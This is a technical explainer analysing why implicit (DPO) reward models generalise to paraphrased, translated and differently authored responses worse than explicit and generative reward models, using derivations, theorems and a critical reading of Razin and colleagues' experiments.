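For any token other than "yes" and "no", this is $0.2-0.4=-0.20$. An irrelevant token such as "banana" would lose as much as "certainly". The step doesn't change the row of either word, and they lose only because "yes" gains more probability than "no" loses. If "yes" had started at 0.2 and "no" at 0.4, both words would have gained 0.20. In this setting, the step treats a synonym like any other word that is absent from the pair. More training doesn't change this, and Razin and colleagues use this result to prove that the implicit model ranks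 pairs of unseen one-token responses no better than chance.

### Longer responses

With longer responses, a synonym can gain less reward than an irrelevant word. If the chosen and rejected responses begin with the same words, the terms for that shared opening cancel. After the first differing word, the contexts are no longer the same, so $-q_a$ may not cancel.

Suppose the chosen response continues with "great" where "excellent" was equally likely. Each had a probability of 0.3, and the remaining 0.4 was spread thinly over many tokens, so the overlap is about 0.18. If an unseen response has "excellent" in a context with the same probabilities, its coefficient with "great" is about $-0.3-0.3+0.18=-0.42$. In that context, the coefficient would be +0.58 for "great" itself and only $0-0.3+0.18=-0.12$ for a word that would never fit there, such as "purple". If nothing in the rejected response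 offsets these terms, the training step lowers the reward more for the synonym than for the nonsensical word.

In slides for a talk on the paper, Razin and colleagues describe the dynamics for distinct tokens as the opposite of an explicit model's. This is correct for "great" and "excellent" at this position, but whether the reward of a whole paraphrase falls depends on thousands of other terms. A paraphrase usually keeps some words of the original, and these have positive coefficients. Commas and articles also occur in the rejected response, where they have the opposite effect.

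This sum is hard to predict. In the earlier study, Razin, Malladi and colleagues derived a similar formula and said that the typical signs of its coefficients were difficult to assess for responses outside the training pair. For the chosen response itself, they found that the coefficients were mostly positive, both with its own tokens and with those of the rejected response. This is consistent with the example, because two positions picked at random usually have little to do with each other, so both negative terms are probably near zero and a small positive overlap remains. Strongly negative coefficients are therefore the exception, and we can't tell from the formula alone whether they are large enough to reverse a ranking.

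### The generative model

A generative reward model also computes its reward from token probabilities, so one might expect it to behave like the implicit model. But its reward is always the probability of "Yes", whichever tokens the response contains. The training loss for a pair is

$$\ell=-\ln\pi(\text{Yes}\mid x,y^+,I)-\ln\pi(\text{No}\mid x,y^-,I)$$

where $I$ is the question that follows the response. Let $\bar h$, $h^+$ and $h^-$ be the representations after the question for the unseen, the chosen and the rejected response. With fixed representations, Razin and colleagues obtain

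$$\Delta r_{\text{generative}}(\bar x,\bar y)\approx\eta\,\pi(\text{Yes}\mid\bar x,\bar y,I)\Big(\gamma^+\langle\bar h,h^+\rangle+\gamma^-\langle\bar h,h^-\rangle\Big)$$

The coefficients $\gamma^+$ and $\gamma^-$ have the same form as $\rho$, but use the tokens "Yes" and "No" instead of the words of the responses. For $\gamma^+$ both tokens are always "Yes", so they always match and the coefficient lies between 0 and 2. Replacing "salty" with "briny" can't change this match. It changes the reward only by changing the representation, which also determines the probabilities of "Yes" and "No".

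The resemblance to the explicit model becomes clearer if "Yes" and "No" share all the probability. Write $s$, $s^+$ and $s^-$ for the probability of "Yes" after the unseen, the chosen and the rejected response. The equation then simplifies to

$$\Delta r_{\text{generative}}\approx2\eta\,s(1-s)\Big((1-s^+)\langle\bar h,h^+\rangle-s^-\langle\bar h,h^-\rangle\Big)$$

If all three probabilities start at one half, this is $\tfrac14\eta\,\langle\bar h,h^+-h^-\rangle$, which is the explicit update apart from the constant. Later in training, the terms for the chosen and rejected responses can have unequal weights. For instance, once the probability of "Yes" for the chosen response is close to one, only the rejected response still has an effect.

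In general, $\gamma^-$ lies between −2 and 1, so similarity to a rejected response can sometimes raise the reward. This requires the model to give substantial probability to tokens other than "Yes" and "No", as an untrained model might if it tends to begin its answer with "The". The derivation leaves out an optional part of the loss that Zhang and colleagues used, which trains the model to keep producing the chosen responses. That part does involve the responses' own tokens.

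### If the representations change too

Developers normally train the whole network, not just its last layer. Razin and colleagues defend their simplification partly by pointing to an earlier reward model that performed competitively even though its network was frozen. Without the simplification, they say, the equations keep the terms above and gain others because the representations change. For an explicit model, the extra term measures whether the same changes to the network's weights would move the unseen and the training representations along $u$. Its value depends on the architecture, which makes it hard to interpret.

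One can see what such terms do in a simpler model that Razin, Malladi and colleagues used. It treats the representation of each context as a set of numbers that gradient descent adjusts directly. For one-token responses to a shared prompt, the training step moves $h$ along $U_{y^+}-U_{y^-}$, the difference between the unembedding rows of the chosen and the rejected token. This adds the following to the change in implicit reward:

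$$\eta g\beta^2\Big\langle U_{\bar y}-\sum_w\pi(w\mid x)\,U_w,\;U_{y^+}-U_{y^-}\Big\rangle$$

"Certainly" and "banana" no longer have to move together, because the result depends on their rows in the matrix. Suppose, as the most favourable case, that "certainly" has exactly the same row as "yes". The additional term is then $0.2\,\lVert U_{\text{yes}}-U_{\text{no}}\rVert^2$, and the total change is

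$$0.2\,\eta g\beta^2\big(\lVert U_{\text{yes}}-U_{\text{no}}\rVert^2-\lVert h\rVert^2\big)$$

"Certainly" now gains reward if the distance between the rows of "yes" and "no" is greater than the length of $h$. The extra terms can therefore work against the original effect, at least for responses to the training prompt. The simpler model doesn't cover other prompts, because it gives each context its own numbers. In a real network all contexts share the same weights, so the change carries over to other prompts in some form.

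Razin and colleagues argue from experiments that the extra terms don't cancel the effect. When they trained all the parameters, the results still matched the predictions. In one controlled test, implicit models misranked nearly all paraphrased pairs. This is good evidence that the extra terms didn't cancel the effect for implicit models in those tests, but nobody measured the terms themselves.

### When the chosen response loses probability

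Training the representations clearly matters for a related effect. The loss depends only on the gap between the two rewards, so it can fall while both responses become less probable, as long as the rejected one declines more. Razin, Malladi and colleagues use the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the average log probability of the chosen responses during such training. If training starts from the reference model, those responses then have negative implicit rewards on average. Accuracy on the training pairs needn't drop, but the lost probability has to go to other responses, whose rewards rise.

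To find out where it goes, they trained three language models with DPO on a single prompt at a time. Each prompt contained a statement, and the model had to agree or disagree with one token. The chosen token lost between 0.21 and 0.96 of probability in the cases they report. Three of them look like this, with the largest drop during training averaged over ten prompts:

| Model | Chosen over rejected | Probability of the chosen token | Notable tokens that gained |
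|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 → 0.03 | other spellings of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | "No" over "Never" | 0.85 → 0.01 | "No" after a space, but also "Yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 0.98 → 0.39 | other spellings of "sure", but also "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |

The spellings differ in capital letters or a leading space, so they are separate tokens. With fixed representations, all tokens outside the training pair would have changed by the same factor, but here the reward spread from "Yes" to other tokens with the same meaning. This counts against any version of the token account in which reward can't spread between tokens at all in implicit models.

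The transfer is unreliable, though, as the second and third rows show. Razin, Malladi and colleagues explain this by the direction $U_{y^+}-U_{y^-}$. "Yes" is affirmative and "No" is negative, so the difference between their rows of $U$ favours affirmations. "No" and "Never" are both negative, so subtracting one row from the other can remove much of what they share, and the remaining direction may align with "Yes".

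Ren and Sutherland had suspected a different cause for the decline of chosen responses, which they called the squeezing effect. In a linear model with one-token responses and a fixed representation, they found that when a gradient step lowers the probability of a rejected response, most of that probability goes to tokens that were already likely. Razin, Malladi and colleagues object that the chosen token can never lose probability in this setting, because training raises its probability more than the squeezing effect lowers it. They conclude that any explanation must include changes in the representations, which the later analysis of reward models leaves out.

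Their proof covers training on one prompt. With several prompts, a chosen response can lose probability even if the representations are fixed. In the worked example, a step on "yes" over "no" also lowers "certainly" on other prompts with similar representations where "yes" is likelier than "no", and "certainly" may be the chosen response to one of them. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) uses the squeezing effect to explain why DPO often works better on responses that the current model wrote. The rejected responses then start out more probable, which weakens the effect. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) treats squeezing and likelihood displacement as the same thing, and traces it to errors that grow quickly in directions where the loss is sharply curved.

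For longer responses, Razin, Malladi and colleagues reduced their formula to a score that one can compute before training. They set all the coefficients to one, since most of them were positive, and obtained

$$\text{CHES}=\Big\langle\sum_kh_{x,y^+_{<k}},\;\sum_lh_{x,y^-_{<l}}\Big\rangle-\Big\lVert\sum_kh_{x,y^+_{<k}}\Big\rVert^2$$

The centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) of a preference pair is high when the chosen and rejected responses have similar hidden representations across their tokens. One test of CHES used models trained on groups of 512 UltraFeedback pairs, each group with a different score. The higher a group's score, the more the probability of its chosen responses fell, and in groups with low scores it rose. Two simpler measures, the edit distance between the responses and the inner product of their final representations, did not predict the decline.

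The effect can make a model less safe even when DPO is meant to make it safer. Razin, Malladi and colleagues trained two chat models to refuse unsafe requests, using pairs of responses that each model had written. The models already refused most of the time, so for over 70% of the prompts both responses were refusals. After training, Llama-3-8B-Instruct refused 33.4% of the training prompts, down from 74.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT refused 54.8%, down from 80.5%. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores prevented the drop.

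## Why an implicit reward model can fail on tokens it has never seen

For a given prompt, one training step changes the implicit rewards of all one-token responses outside the training pair by the same amount. Razin and colleagues follow this through to the end of training. They prove that, in a simplified setting, an implicit reward model never learns to rank two responses whose tokens were absent from training, whereas an explicit one can. Their theorem makes three assumptions:

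- The hidden representations stay fixed during training.
- Every response in the training set is a single token.
- Some linear head ranks all the training pairs correctly, and so does some unembedding matrix.

Both models train by gradient descent on all the pairs at once, and the reference model is the implicit model's own starting point. The learning rate must stay below $2/(B^2\max\{\beta^2,1\})$, where $B$ is the length of the longest training representation. Test prompts can be old or new, but test responses must be single tokens that never occur as responses in training. Then:

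- Both models reach an accuracy of 1 on the training pairs.
- The implicit model's accuracy on the test pairs is exactly 0.5 at every step.
- From some step on, the explicit model ranks correctly at least those test pairs that the max-margin separator ranks correctly.

The max-margin separator is the smallest vector that separates every chosen from every rejected training representation by a margin of at least one:

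$$u^*=\arg\min_u\lVert u\rVert^2\quad\text{such that}\quad\langle u,\,h_{x,y^+}-h_{x,y^-}\rangle\ge1\ \text{ for every training pair}$$

The 0.5 comes entirely from ties, because the implicit model gives both unseen tokens the same reward.

### Why the rows of unseen tokens never move

Two one-token responses to the same prompt share the sum in the softmax, so it cancels when we subtract one reward from the other. With $U(0)$ for the matrix before training, the two gaps between chosen and rejected rewards are

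$$\text{implicit:}\quad\beta\,\big\langle (U_{y^+}-U_{y^-})-(U_{y^+}(0)-U_{y^-}(0)),\;h_x\big\rangle$$

$$\text{explicit:}\quad\big\langle u,\;h_{x,y^+}-h_{x,y^-}\big\rangle$$

Each gap is a linear function of the trained parameters (plus a constant, in the implicit case), so minimising the Bradley-Terry loss is logistic regression. The loss is convex, so gradient descent can't get stuck in a poor local minimum. The third assumption guarantees that some parameters make every gap positive, and scaling them up brings the loss arbitrarily close to zero. Gradient descent therefore drives the loss to zero. Once the average loss over $n$ pairs is below $\ln 2/n$, each pair's loss is below $\ln 2$, so the model ranks every training pair correctly.

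The only rows of $U$ in the implicit gap for a training pair are those of its two tokens. If a token is never a training response, its row therefore has zero gradient and keeps its initial value. For a test pair of two such tokens, the two brackets in the implicit formula are equal, so the gap is zero however good the representations are. Even if "certainly" starts with nearly the same row as "yes", training on "yes" doesn't help the model rank "certainly" above "never".

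The implicit reward model fails in this way only when both tokens are unseen. Suppose the training pairs have "yes" as the chosen response and "no" as the rejected one, and the test pair is "certainly" over "no". Training has lowered the score of "no" on prompts like those in the training set, so the model ranks "certainly" higher on such prompts even though the score of "certainly" hasn't changed.

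### Where the explicit head ends up

The loss approaches zero but never reaches it, so the head's weight vector keeps growing, though only its direction affects the ranking. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) derived the limit of this direction in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*.

Each training pair pushes the head along its difference vector, the chosen representation minus the rejected one. Once the gaps are large, the strength of the push is roughly $e^{-\text{gap}}$. As the head grows, the pairs with the smallest gaps come to outweigh all the others, and the head's direction becomes a combination of their difference vectors with non-negative weights. This is the condition that characterises the max-margin separator. In full, the head after $t$ steps is

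$$u(t)=u^*\ln t+\rho(t)$$

where the remainder $\rho(t)$ grows at most like $\ln\ln t$, so that the first term eventually determines the direction.

The direction of the explicit model's head approaches that of $u^*$, so each test pair that $u^*$ ranks correctly is also ranked correctly by the model from some training step on. Because the test set is finite, the model eventually ranks all such pairs correctly at once. By the same argument, it eventually misranks every pair that $u^*$ misranks. The theorem says "at least" only because the model may correctly rank some pairs that $u^*$ ties.

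### Meaning and wording in two dimensions

Suppose two numbers represent each reply, one for how strongly it agrees and one for how formal its wording is. With a single training pair, the max-margin separator is the difference vector divided by its squared length.

Suppose the training pair is "yes" over "no", with a difference of (2, 0). The replies differ in meaning but not in formality, so $u^*=(0.5,\,0)$. An unseen pair, "certainly" over "never", has a difference of (1.5, 0.1). The explicit model's reward gap is $0.5\times1.5=0.75$, so it ranks the pair correctly, but the implicit model gives both replies the same reward.

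Now let the training pair be "certainly" over "nah", and suppose that the network's representations of the two differ by 0.5 in agreement and 2 in formality. The separator is $(0.5,\,2)/4.25\approx(0.12,\,0.47)$, which puts four times as much weight on formality as on agreement. For the unseen pair "yeah" over "negative", with a difference of (1, −0.5), the gap is $0.12-0.24=-0.12$. The explicit model ranks this pair wrongly, so the implicit model's tie is the better result. An explicit model therefore also learns wording when its representations of the training responses differ more in wording than in meaning.

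More varied training data can correct this. If we add a pair with the difference (0.5, −2), in which the agreeing reply is the casual one, the separator becomes (2, 0), which ignores formality. In the limit, one such pair among a hundred is enough, because the max-margin separator depends on which pairs exist, not how many there are of each.

Training can take many steps to approach this limit, though. With 99 pairs of the formal kind and one of the casual kind, the first step from $u=0$ follows the average difference, (0.5, 1.96), and wrongly ranks "negative" above "yeah". At a learning rate of 1, the head needs roughly fifty steps to rank this unseen pair correctly and several hundred to rank the exceptional training pair correctly. In general, Soudry and colleagues show that the distance to the final direction shrinks only like $1/\ln t$, so halving the distance that remains after a thousand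 steps takes a million steps. Developers often train reward models for only one or two passes over the data, so the average difference may describe the result better than the max-margin separator.

### Whether the result holds for Adam

Developers usually train with Adam rather than plain gradient descent. Adam is an optimiser that rescales each parameter's step by the size of its recent gradients. The implicit half of the theorem still holds, because Adam, like gradient descent, doesn't change a parameter whose gradient has always been zero. Weight decay, which shrinks all parameters slightly at every step, would break the tie by making the implicit reward favour whichever unseen token had the lower probability under the reference model. This would be little improvement, because that ranking has nothing to do with the preference pairs.

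Switching to Adam does change the result for the explicit model. *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* (Zhang, Zou and Cao, 2024) proves that Adam on the full dataset maximises a different margin from gradient descent. Gradient descent makes the smallest gap as large as possible among vectors of a fixed Euclidean length, whereas Adam does so among vectors whose largest entry in absolute value is fixed. In the second example, Adam gives the direction (1, 1) instead of (0.12, 0.47). The gap for "yeah" over "negative" is then $1-0.5=0.5$, so the explicit model ranks the pair correctly.

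Adam may not reliably protect against superficial cues, because its result depends on the coordinate axes, and individual entries of a representation may not stand for meaning or wording. If we rotate the axes of the example by 45 degrees, Adam's solution puts all its weight on formality and gets the pair wrong. Gradient descent gives the same ranking whichever way the axes point.

The proof by Zhang, Zou and Cao leaves out a small constant that Adam implementations add for numerical stability, usually $10^{-8}$. Earlier work showed that with this constant, Adam eventually behaves like gradient descent and reaches the ordinary max-margin separator. Zhang, Zou and Cao reply that people seldom train long enough for this to matter. Batch size also matters. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) constructs datasets on which Adam with one example per step reaches the ordinary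 separator even though full-batch Adam does not. In all these cases the explicit model still generalises through its representations, but $u^*$ may not be the right vector for predicting which unseen pairs it will rank correctly.

### What one-token responses leave out

The part of the proof about explicit reward models doesn't need the one-token assumption, because the head takes a single vector as input however long the response is.

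For the implicit model, the assumption is essential. In longer responses, the softmax sums no longer cancel once the chosen and the rejected response diverge, so the row of a token $w$ that occurs in neither has a gradient after all. One training step adds

$$\eta g\beta\Big(\sum_l\pi(w\mid x,y^-_{<l})\,h_{x,y^-_{<l}}-\sum_l\pi(w\mid x,y^+_{<l})\,h_{x,y^+_{<l}}\Big)$$

to it. This is how a synonym can lose reward, as "excellent" did in the earlier example with "great".

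Accuracy on reworded responses can therefore fall below 0.5, which the theorem's ties can't explain. The theorem covers the extreme case in which a response shares no tokens with the training responses. Real paraphrases usually share some of their tokens, since a few thousand long training responses contain most everyday words.

### What changes when the whole network trains

The exact tie also depends on frozen representations. Suppose the responses are still single tokens but the network's other weights train too. The row of an unseen token still has a gradient of zero (unless the network also uses the matrix to encode its input, as some do), but the representation of the prompt moves from $h_x(0)$ to $h_x(t)$. The gap between two unseen tokens becomes

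$$\beta\,\big\langle U_{y^+}(0)-U_{y^-}(0),\;h_x(t)-h_x(0)\big\rangle$$

The implicit model can therefore generalise to unseen tokens through information that the rows of $U$ encoded before training, much as "certainly" could gain reward in the earlier example with trained representations.

The explicit model no longer has a fixed set of representations for $u^*$ to separate. In *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Nacson, Lee and colleagues (2018) show that gradient descent still converges to the max-margin direction when it trains every layer of a linear network of any depth. Language models aren't linear, so this suggests but doesn't prove that the same holds for them.

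Razin and colleagues checked whether the condition in their theorem held in their controlled test, in which they trained all the weights. For each reworded pair, they calculated the inner product between the difference vector and a max-margin separator for the training representations. It was positive for all pairs with instruction-tuned models and for about 97% with base models, and the explicit models ranked the reworded pairs correctly. This agrees with the theorem, but the check is lenient because so few pairs had negative inner products. A stricter check would include many such pairs, to see whether the explicit model ranks them incorrectly.

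### New prompts with the same responses

Im and Li (2025) reach a more favourable conclusion about implicit reward models in *Can DPO Learn Diverse Human Values?*, which studies how well DPO generalises. The first version of the paper, *On the Generalization of Preference Learning with DPO* (2024), assumes one-token responses and fixed representations, much as Razin and colleagues do. But it tests on new prompts with the same responses as in training.

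Their main example uses statements that fit or don't fit a persona. To give a model a risk-averse persona, one asks whether it would say a certain statement, and trains it to prefer "Yes" for cautious statements and "No" for reckless ones. Im and Li show that one training pair changes the reward gap of a new pair at a rate proportional to

$$(e_{\bar y^+}-e_{\bar y^-})^\top(e_{y^+}-e_{y^-})\;\langle h_{\bar x},h_x\rangle$$

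where $e_y$ is a vector with a one in the position of token $y$ and zeros elsewhere. The inner product compares the two prompts. The factor before it depends only on which tokens the pairs share:

| New pair | Factor with the training pair "Yes" over "No" |
|---|---|
| "Yes" over "No" | 2 |
| "Yes" over "Never" | 1 |
| "Certainly" over "Never" | 0 |
| "No" over "Yes" | −2 |

The zero in the third row is the failure that Razin and colleagues prove. When the responses stay the same, the factor is 2 or −2, and the outcome depends on the representations of the prompts. The model ranks the responses to a new cautious statement correctly if the statement's representation is closer to those of the cautious training statements than to those of the reckless ones. An implicit reward model thus does generalise through hidden representations, specifically those of the prompt. The two theorems are consistent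 because they apply the same dynamics to different test pairs.

Im and Li's theorem assumes that the prompts form $K$ pairs of clusters, one pair for each persona or value, with $Q$ training examples per cluster. If the clusters are tight and don't interfere much, then with high probability the share of misranked new prompts is at most

$$2KQ^2e^{-Q^{1/4}/6}$$

This tends to zero as $Q$ grows, but even for $K=1$ it drops below one only when each cluster has more than five billion examples. Im and Li present it as a simplified version of a tighter bound, and it is more useful for explaining what helps than for predicting accuracy. They also trained all the weights of Llama-2-7B on 1 to 16 personas. The reward gaps on new statements grew in every case, though more slowly with more personas, as the theory would suggest.

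Razin and colleagues took the prompts for their controlled test from the same persona dataset, so their results bear on both theorems. Their implicit reward models ranked the original responses perfectly on new statements, as one would expect from Im and Li, but failed when the responses were reworded.

Razin and colleagues consider unseen responses the more realistic case. This is true of open-ended chat, where hardly any response occurs twice. But a reward model for yes-or-no or multiple-choice answers is in the situation that Im and Li describe. For longer responses, Im and Li derive an update with the same components as Razin and colleagues' update, but they prove no guarantee and call the problem "highly non-trivial".

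## Tests with paraphrased and translated responses

The theorems don't cover implicit reward models as they are usually trained, with all weights updated on responses of ordinary length, so the evidence for that case comes from experiments. Razin and colleagues ran a small test using responses they had all written by hand, and two larger ones using existing preference datasets.

### Agreement in new words

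The small test uses the Persona dataset, whose prompts ask a language model whether it agrees with a statement. From the 500 prompts about agreeableness, Razin and colleagues drew 80 for training and 40 for testing. The chosen response always agrees with the statement and the rejected one always disagrees, so the reward model only has to tell agreement from disagreement. Each response consists of an opening and an answer:

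| Responses | Opening | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original, chosen | "A truthful reply is" or "In my view, the answer is" | "yes" or "sure" |
| Original, rejected | "Considering the statement, I say" or "My judgement:" | "no" or "never" |
| Paraphrased, chosen | "My response would be" | "certainly" or "absolutely" |
| Paraphrased, rejected | "I lean toward" | "not really" or "nope" |

They assigned the original responses to the prompts at random. They then trained explicit and implicit reward models from four language models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters: Pythia-1B, Llama-3.2-1B, its instruction-tuned version, and Qwen-2.5-1.5B-Instruct. Training updated all the weights over fifty passes through the data.

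The explicit and implicit models both ranked every original pair correctly, on training and test statements. On the paraphrased pairs, the explicit models again had an accuracy of 1, but the implicit models had an accuracy of only 0.022 on the training statements and 0.019 on the test statements. Since the implicit models did about as badly on statements they had seen in training as on new ones, the new wording of the responses must have caused the failure. Changing the learning rate or $\beta$ didn't help. Razin and colleagues also trained generative reward models on the same data, and these ranked all the paraphrased pairs correctly.

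### Why the accuracy is near zero and not one half

The theorem about unseen tokens predicts an accuracy of 0.5, because the implicit model gives both responses the same reward. A model that had learned nothing about the new wordings would also get about half the pairs right. These models got almost all the pairs wrong, so training must have taught them something that made them favour the wrong response.

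Two of the theorem's assumptions fail here because training changed the representations and the responses were several tokens long, so the rows of unseen tokens could also change. Razin and colleagues interpret the result as the reversal their equations allow, in which raising the reward of one response lowers that of a paraphrase, as with "yes" and "certainly" in the earlier example.

The published wordings suggest another possible cause, though the experiment did not establish it. Both paraphrased chosen responses begin with "My", and so do two of the four original rejected responses. Training therefore taught the implicit model to make "My" less probable at the start of a response. The paraphrased rejected responses begin with "I", which no training response does.

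The factor that Im and Li derived for one-token responses shows the direction of the effect. If we apply it to the first tokens alone, the new pair has "My" as the chosen token and "I" as the rejected one. Its factor with a training pair is −1 if the training pair's rejected response begins with "My" and 0 if it begins with "Considering". So about half of the training pairs push the first token's share of the reward gap in the wrong direction, and none push it in the right direction.

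Later tokens may partly offset this. After "My", training makes "judgement" less probable, which leaves more probability for alternatives such as "response". "I" occurs in two of the original rejected responses, but in mid-sentence, where most tokenisers treat it as a different token. It's therefore hard to tell from the wordings alone how much the first word matters.

One could test this by swapping the openings, so that the test pairs become "I lean toward certainly" over "My response would be nope". If the implicit models then ranked most pairs correctly, the openings would be the main cause. If their accuracy stayed near zero, the main cause would be the answers.

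Either cause would count as reliance on tokens. An implicit model that penalises responses for beginning with "My" has learned a token-level cue, and the explicit models trained on the same pairs did not fail in this way. But if the openings caused the failure, the experiment doesn't support the more surprising claim that synonyms of good answers lose reward.

The experiment is also narrower than its number of runs suggests. Its two chosen and two rejected paraphrases make only four different pairs of sentences, which are repeated over all the statements, models and random seeds. We can conclude from the accuracy of 0.02 that the implicit models reliably misrank these four pairs, but we can't estimate how often they misrank paraphrases in general.

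### Chat responses reworded by GPT-4.1

For a more realistic test, Razin and colleagues trained reward models on 2,000 pairs from UltraFeedback. They started from six instruction-tuned models of 1 to 8 billion parameters from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, with three runs each. Both types of reward model averaged above 99% accuracy on the training pairs, with similar losses, so neither had an advantage on new data from fitting the training set better.

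Each test set has 200 pairs. GPT-4.1 paraphrased both responses in each held-out UltraFeedback pair, with instructions to keep the meaning and reuse as little of the wording as possible. It also translated the original responses into French and Spanish. The prompts stayed in English.

Razin and colleagues read a sample of 40 paraphrases and judged 39 valid. GPT-5 mini checked all 400 and marked nine as possibly invalid. Even if those nine came from different pairs and each made a correct ranking wrong, they would lower accuracy by only 4.5 points. But both checks compared paraphrases only with their originals, so they would miss cases where paraphrasing removed a difference in style between the two responses in a pair.

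The accuracies after training on chat, in per cent, were:

| Test set | Explicit | Implicit | Generative |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, original | 75.2 | 64.6 | 71.4 |
| UltraFeedback, paraphrased | 68.7 | 57.9 | 66.7 |
| UltraFeedback, French | 64.5 | 61.6 | 66.0 |
| UltraFeedback, Spanish | 66.2 | 61.2 | 67.2 |
| RewardBench mathematics | 51.3 | 73.7 | 49.7 |
| RewardMATH | 59.4 | 59.3 | 56.5 |
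| RewardBench code | 75.4 | 83.0 | 78.6 |

The explicit model did better than the implicit one on all four chat sets. Six starting models with three runs each give 18 comparisons per test set, and a difference of less than one point counts as a tie. The explicit model won all 18 comparisons on the original responses, all 18 on the paraphrases, 13 on the French translations and 16 on the Spanish ones. The pattern stayed the same when Razin and colleagues tried other learning rates and values of $\beta$ with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

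The standard deviations they report are mostly below one point, but these measure only variation between training runs. With only 200 pairs, an accuracy of 65% also has a sampling standard error of about 3.4 points. Some of this error cancels when two reward models are tested on the same pairs. The difference of about 11 points on paraphrases is still unlikely to be due to the choice of pairs, but the 2.9-point difference on French could be.

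The generative model's reward is also a token probability, but always that of "Yes". On reworded chat it scored about as well as the explicit model and clearly better than the implicit one, so using token probabilities doesn't by itself explain the implicit model's weakness. It seems to matter that the implicit model uses the probabilities of the response's own tokens, as the equations suggest. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the generative model also trained with a different loss.

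### Whether rewording hurts the implicit model more

It is tempting to take the table as proof that paraphrase and translation do more damage to implicit reward models. But the implicit model was already 10.6 points behind on the original responses. To see what rewording adds, one has to compare each model with its own accuracy before the change. The next table gives the loss in percentage points, with the share of the model's accuracy above 50% that this represents in brackets:

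| Change | Explicit | Implicit | Generative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 6.5 (26%) | 6.7 (46%) | 4.7 (22%) |
| French | 10.7 (42%) | 3.0 (21%) | 5.4 (25%) |
| Spanish | 9.0 (36%) | 3.4 (23%) | 4.2 (20%) |

Paraphrasing lowers the explicit and implicit models' accuracy by practically the same number of points, while translation lowers the explicit model's accuracy by about three times as many points as the implicit model's. Razin and colleagues acknowledge that explicit models lose accuracy too. Their claim that implicit models are less robust refers to accuracy after rewording, which is still higher for the explicit model. But robustness usually means how little a change lowers a model's performance, and in that sense these chat results don't show that the implicit model is less robust.

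They answer that even in-distribution testing is close to a token-level shift, so the original test responses are not a neutral baseline. The implicit model would then have lost most of its accuracy before any paraphrasing. This explanation is consistent with the theory, and it is more plausible because both types of model fitted the training pairs equally well.

But the answer also weakens the experiment as a test. If the gap on ordinary chat already counts as an effect of new wording, the paraphrased set adds little evidence, since the gap there is the same size. Ordinary held-out pairs also have new prompts and new content, so an implicit model could do worse on them for reasons other than wording. Lin and colleagues found no consistent gap on familiar data, so the size of the gap may depend on details such as the small training set.

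A better baseline would be the training responses, which both types of reward model rank almost perfectly. One could paraphrase those 2,000 pairs and measure how far each model's accuracy falls. The Persona experiment did this on a small scale, and accuracy fell from 1 to 0.022 for the implicit models but didn't fall for the explicit ones. The published chat results don't include this test.

The figures in brackets account for the fact that picking at random gives 50% accuracy, so the implicit model, which started at 64.6%, had a smaller margin above chance. Suppose that a reward model reliably ranks some share of the pairs correctly and picks at random on the others. An accuracy of 75.2% then means that it reliably ranks 50.4% of the pairs, and 64.6% means 29.2%. Under this assumption, paraphrase reduces the share that the implicit model reliably ranks by nearly half and the explicit model's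 share by only a quarter, as one would expect if the implicit model relied more on tokens.

On the same measure, however, the implicit model scored more than three points higher on both translations than on the paraphrases, while the explicit model scored higher on the paraphrases. If the implicit model relied on surface tokens, translation should have hurt it more, because it replaces more tokens than paraphrasing does. Small language models may represent French and Spanish less well than English, which would hurt a reward model that depends on representations, but that wouldn't explain why the implicit model did better on translations. Perhaps GPT-4.1 kept more of the difference in style between the two responses when it translated them than when it had to avoid their wording. With 200 pairs, the gap in scores could also be partly noise.

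A fall in accuracy can also understate how many individual rankings changed, so counting the reversed rankings would test the claim more directly than measuring the fall in points or shares.

### Training on mathematics

Outside the Persona test, the largest gap comes from reward models that Razin and colleagues trained on 1,000 pairs from RewardMATH, a set of correct and incorrect solutions to mathematics problems. They used the same six starting models and the same kinds of test data:

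| Test set | Explicit | Implicit | Generative |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardMATH, held-out pairs | 97.1 | 97.2 | 97.9 |
| RewardBench mathematics | 98.8 | 51.5 | 91.8 |
| UltraFeedback, original | 48.7 | 47.5 | 54.0 |
| UltraFeedback, paraphrased | 46.7 | 43.3 | 53.0 |
| UltraFeedback, French | 48.4 | 47.5 | 55.2 |
| UltraFeedback, Spanish | 48.5 | 46.2 | 54.8 |
| RewardBench code | 60.4 | 74.0 | 64.5 |

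Explicit and implicit reward models both get 97% of the held-out RewardMATH pairs right, but on RewardBench's mathematics pairs the explicit model's accuracy rises slightly while the implicit model's drops to chance. Razin and colleagues call this change of test set a token-level shift. If that description is right, this result is much stronger evidence than the chat results, because a lower starting accuracy can't explain the implicit model's drop.

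Whether it is the right description depends on who wrote the solutions. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2024) built RewardMATH because they distrusted RewardBench's mathematics pairs. In *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning*, they object that people often skip steps, so that human solutions look different from machine-generated ones. *AceMath* (2024), which evaluates reward models on both benchmarks, describes the authorship in more detail:

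| Benchmark | Correct solution | Incorrect solutions |
|---|---|---|
| RewardMATH | GPT-4's rewrite | nine, by various models |
| RewardBench mathematics | written by a person | one, by GPT-4 |

So the chosen and rejected solutions have different authors in both benchmarks. GPT-4 wrote the better solution of each pair in the training data but the worse one in the RewardBench test. A reward model that had learned to favour GPT-4's writing style would score higher on RewardMATH and lower on RewardBench. A preference for detail could have a similar effect, since the human solutions tend to be shorter and less detailed.

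This cue would still be superficial, so an implicit model that relied on it would broadly support the thesis. But the test would then also reverse the relation between a style and the label, which can lower accuracy much further than unfamiliar wording alone. The 47-point gap may therefore not come from rewording alone.

A comparison across the two tables makes a cue of this kind more likely. The implicit model trained on chat got 73.7% of RewardBench's mathematics pairs right, while the one trained on mathematics got only 51.5%. If unfamiliar words in the RewardBench solutions were the only difficulty, the model trained on chat should not have done better.

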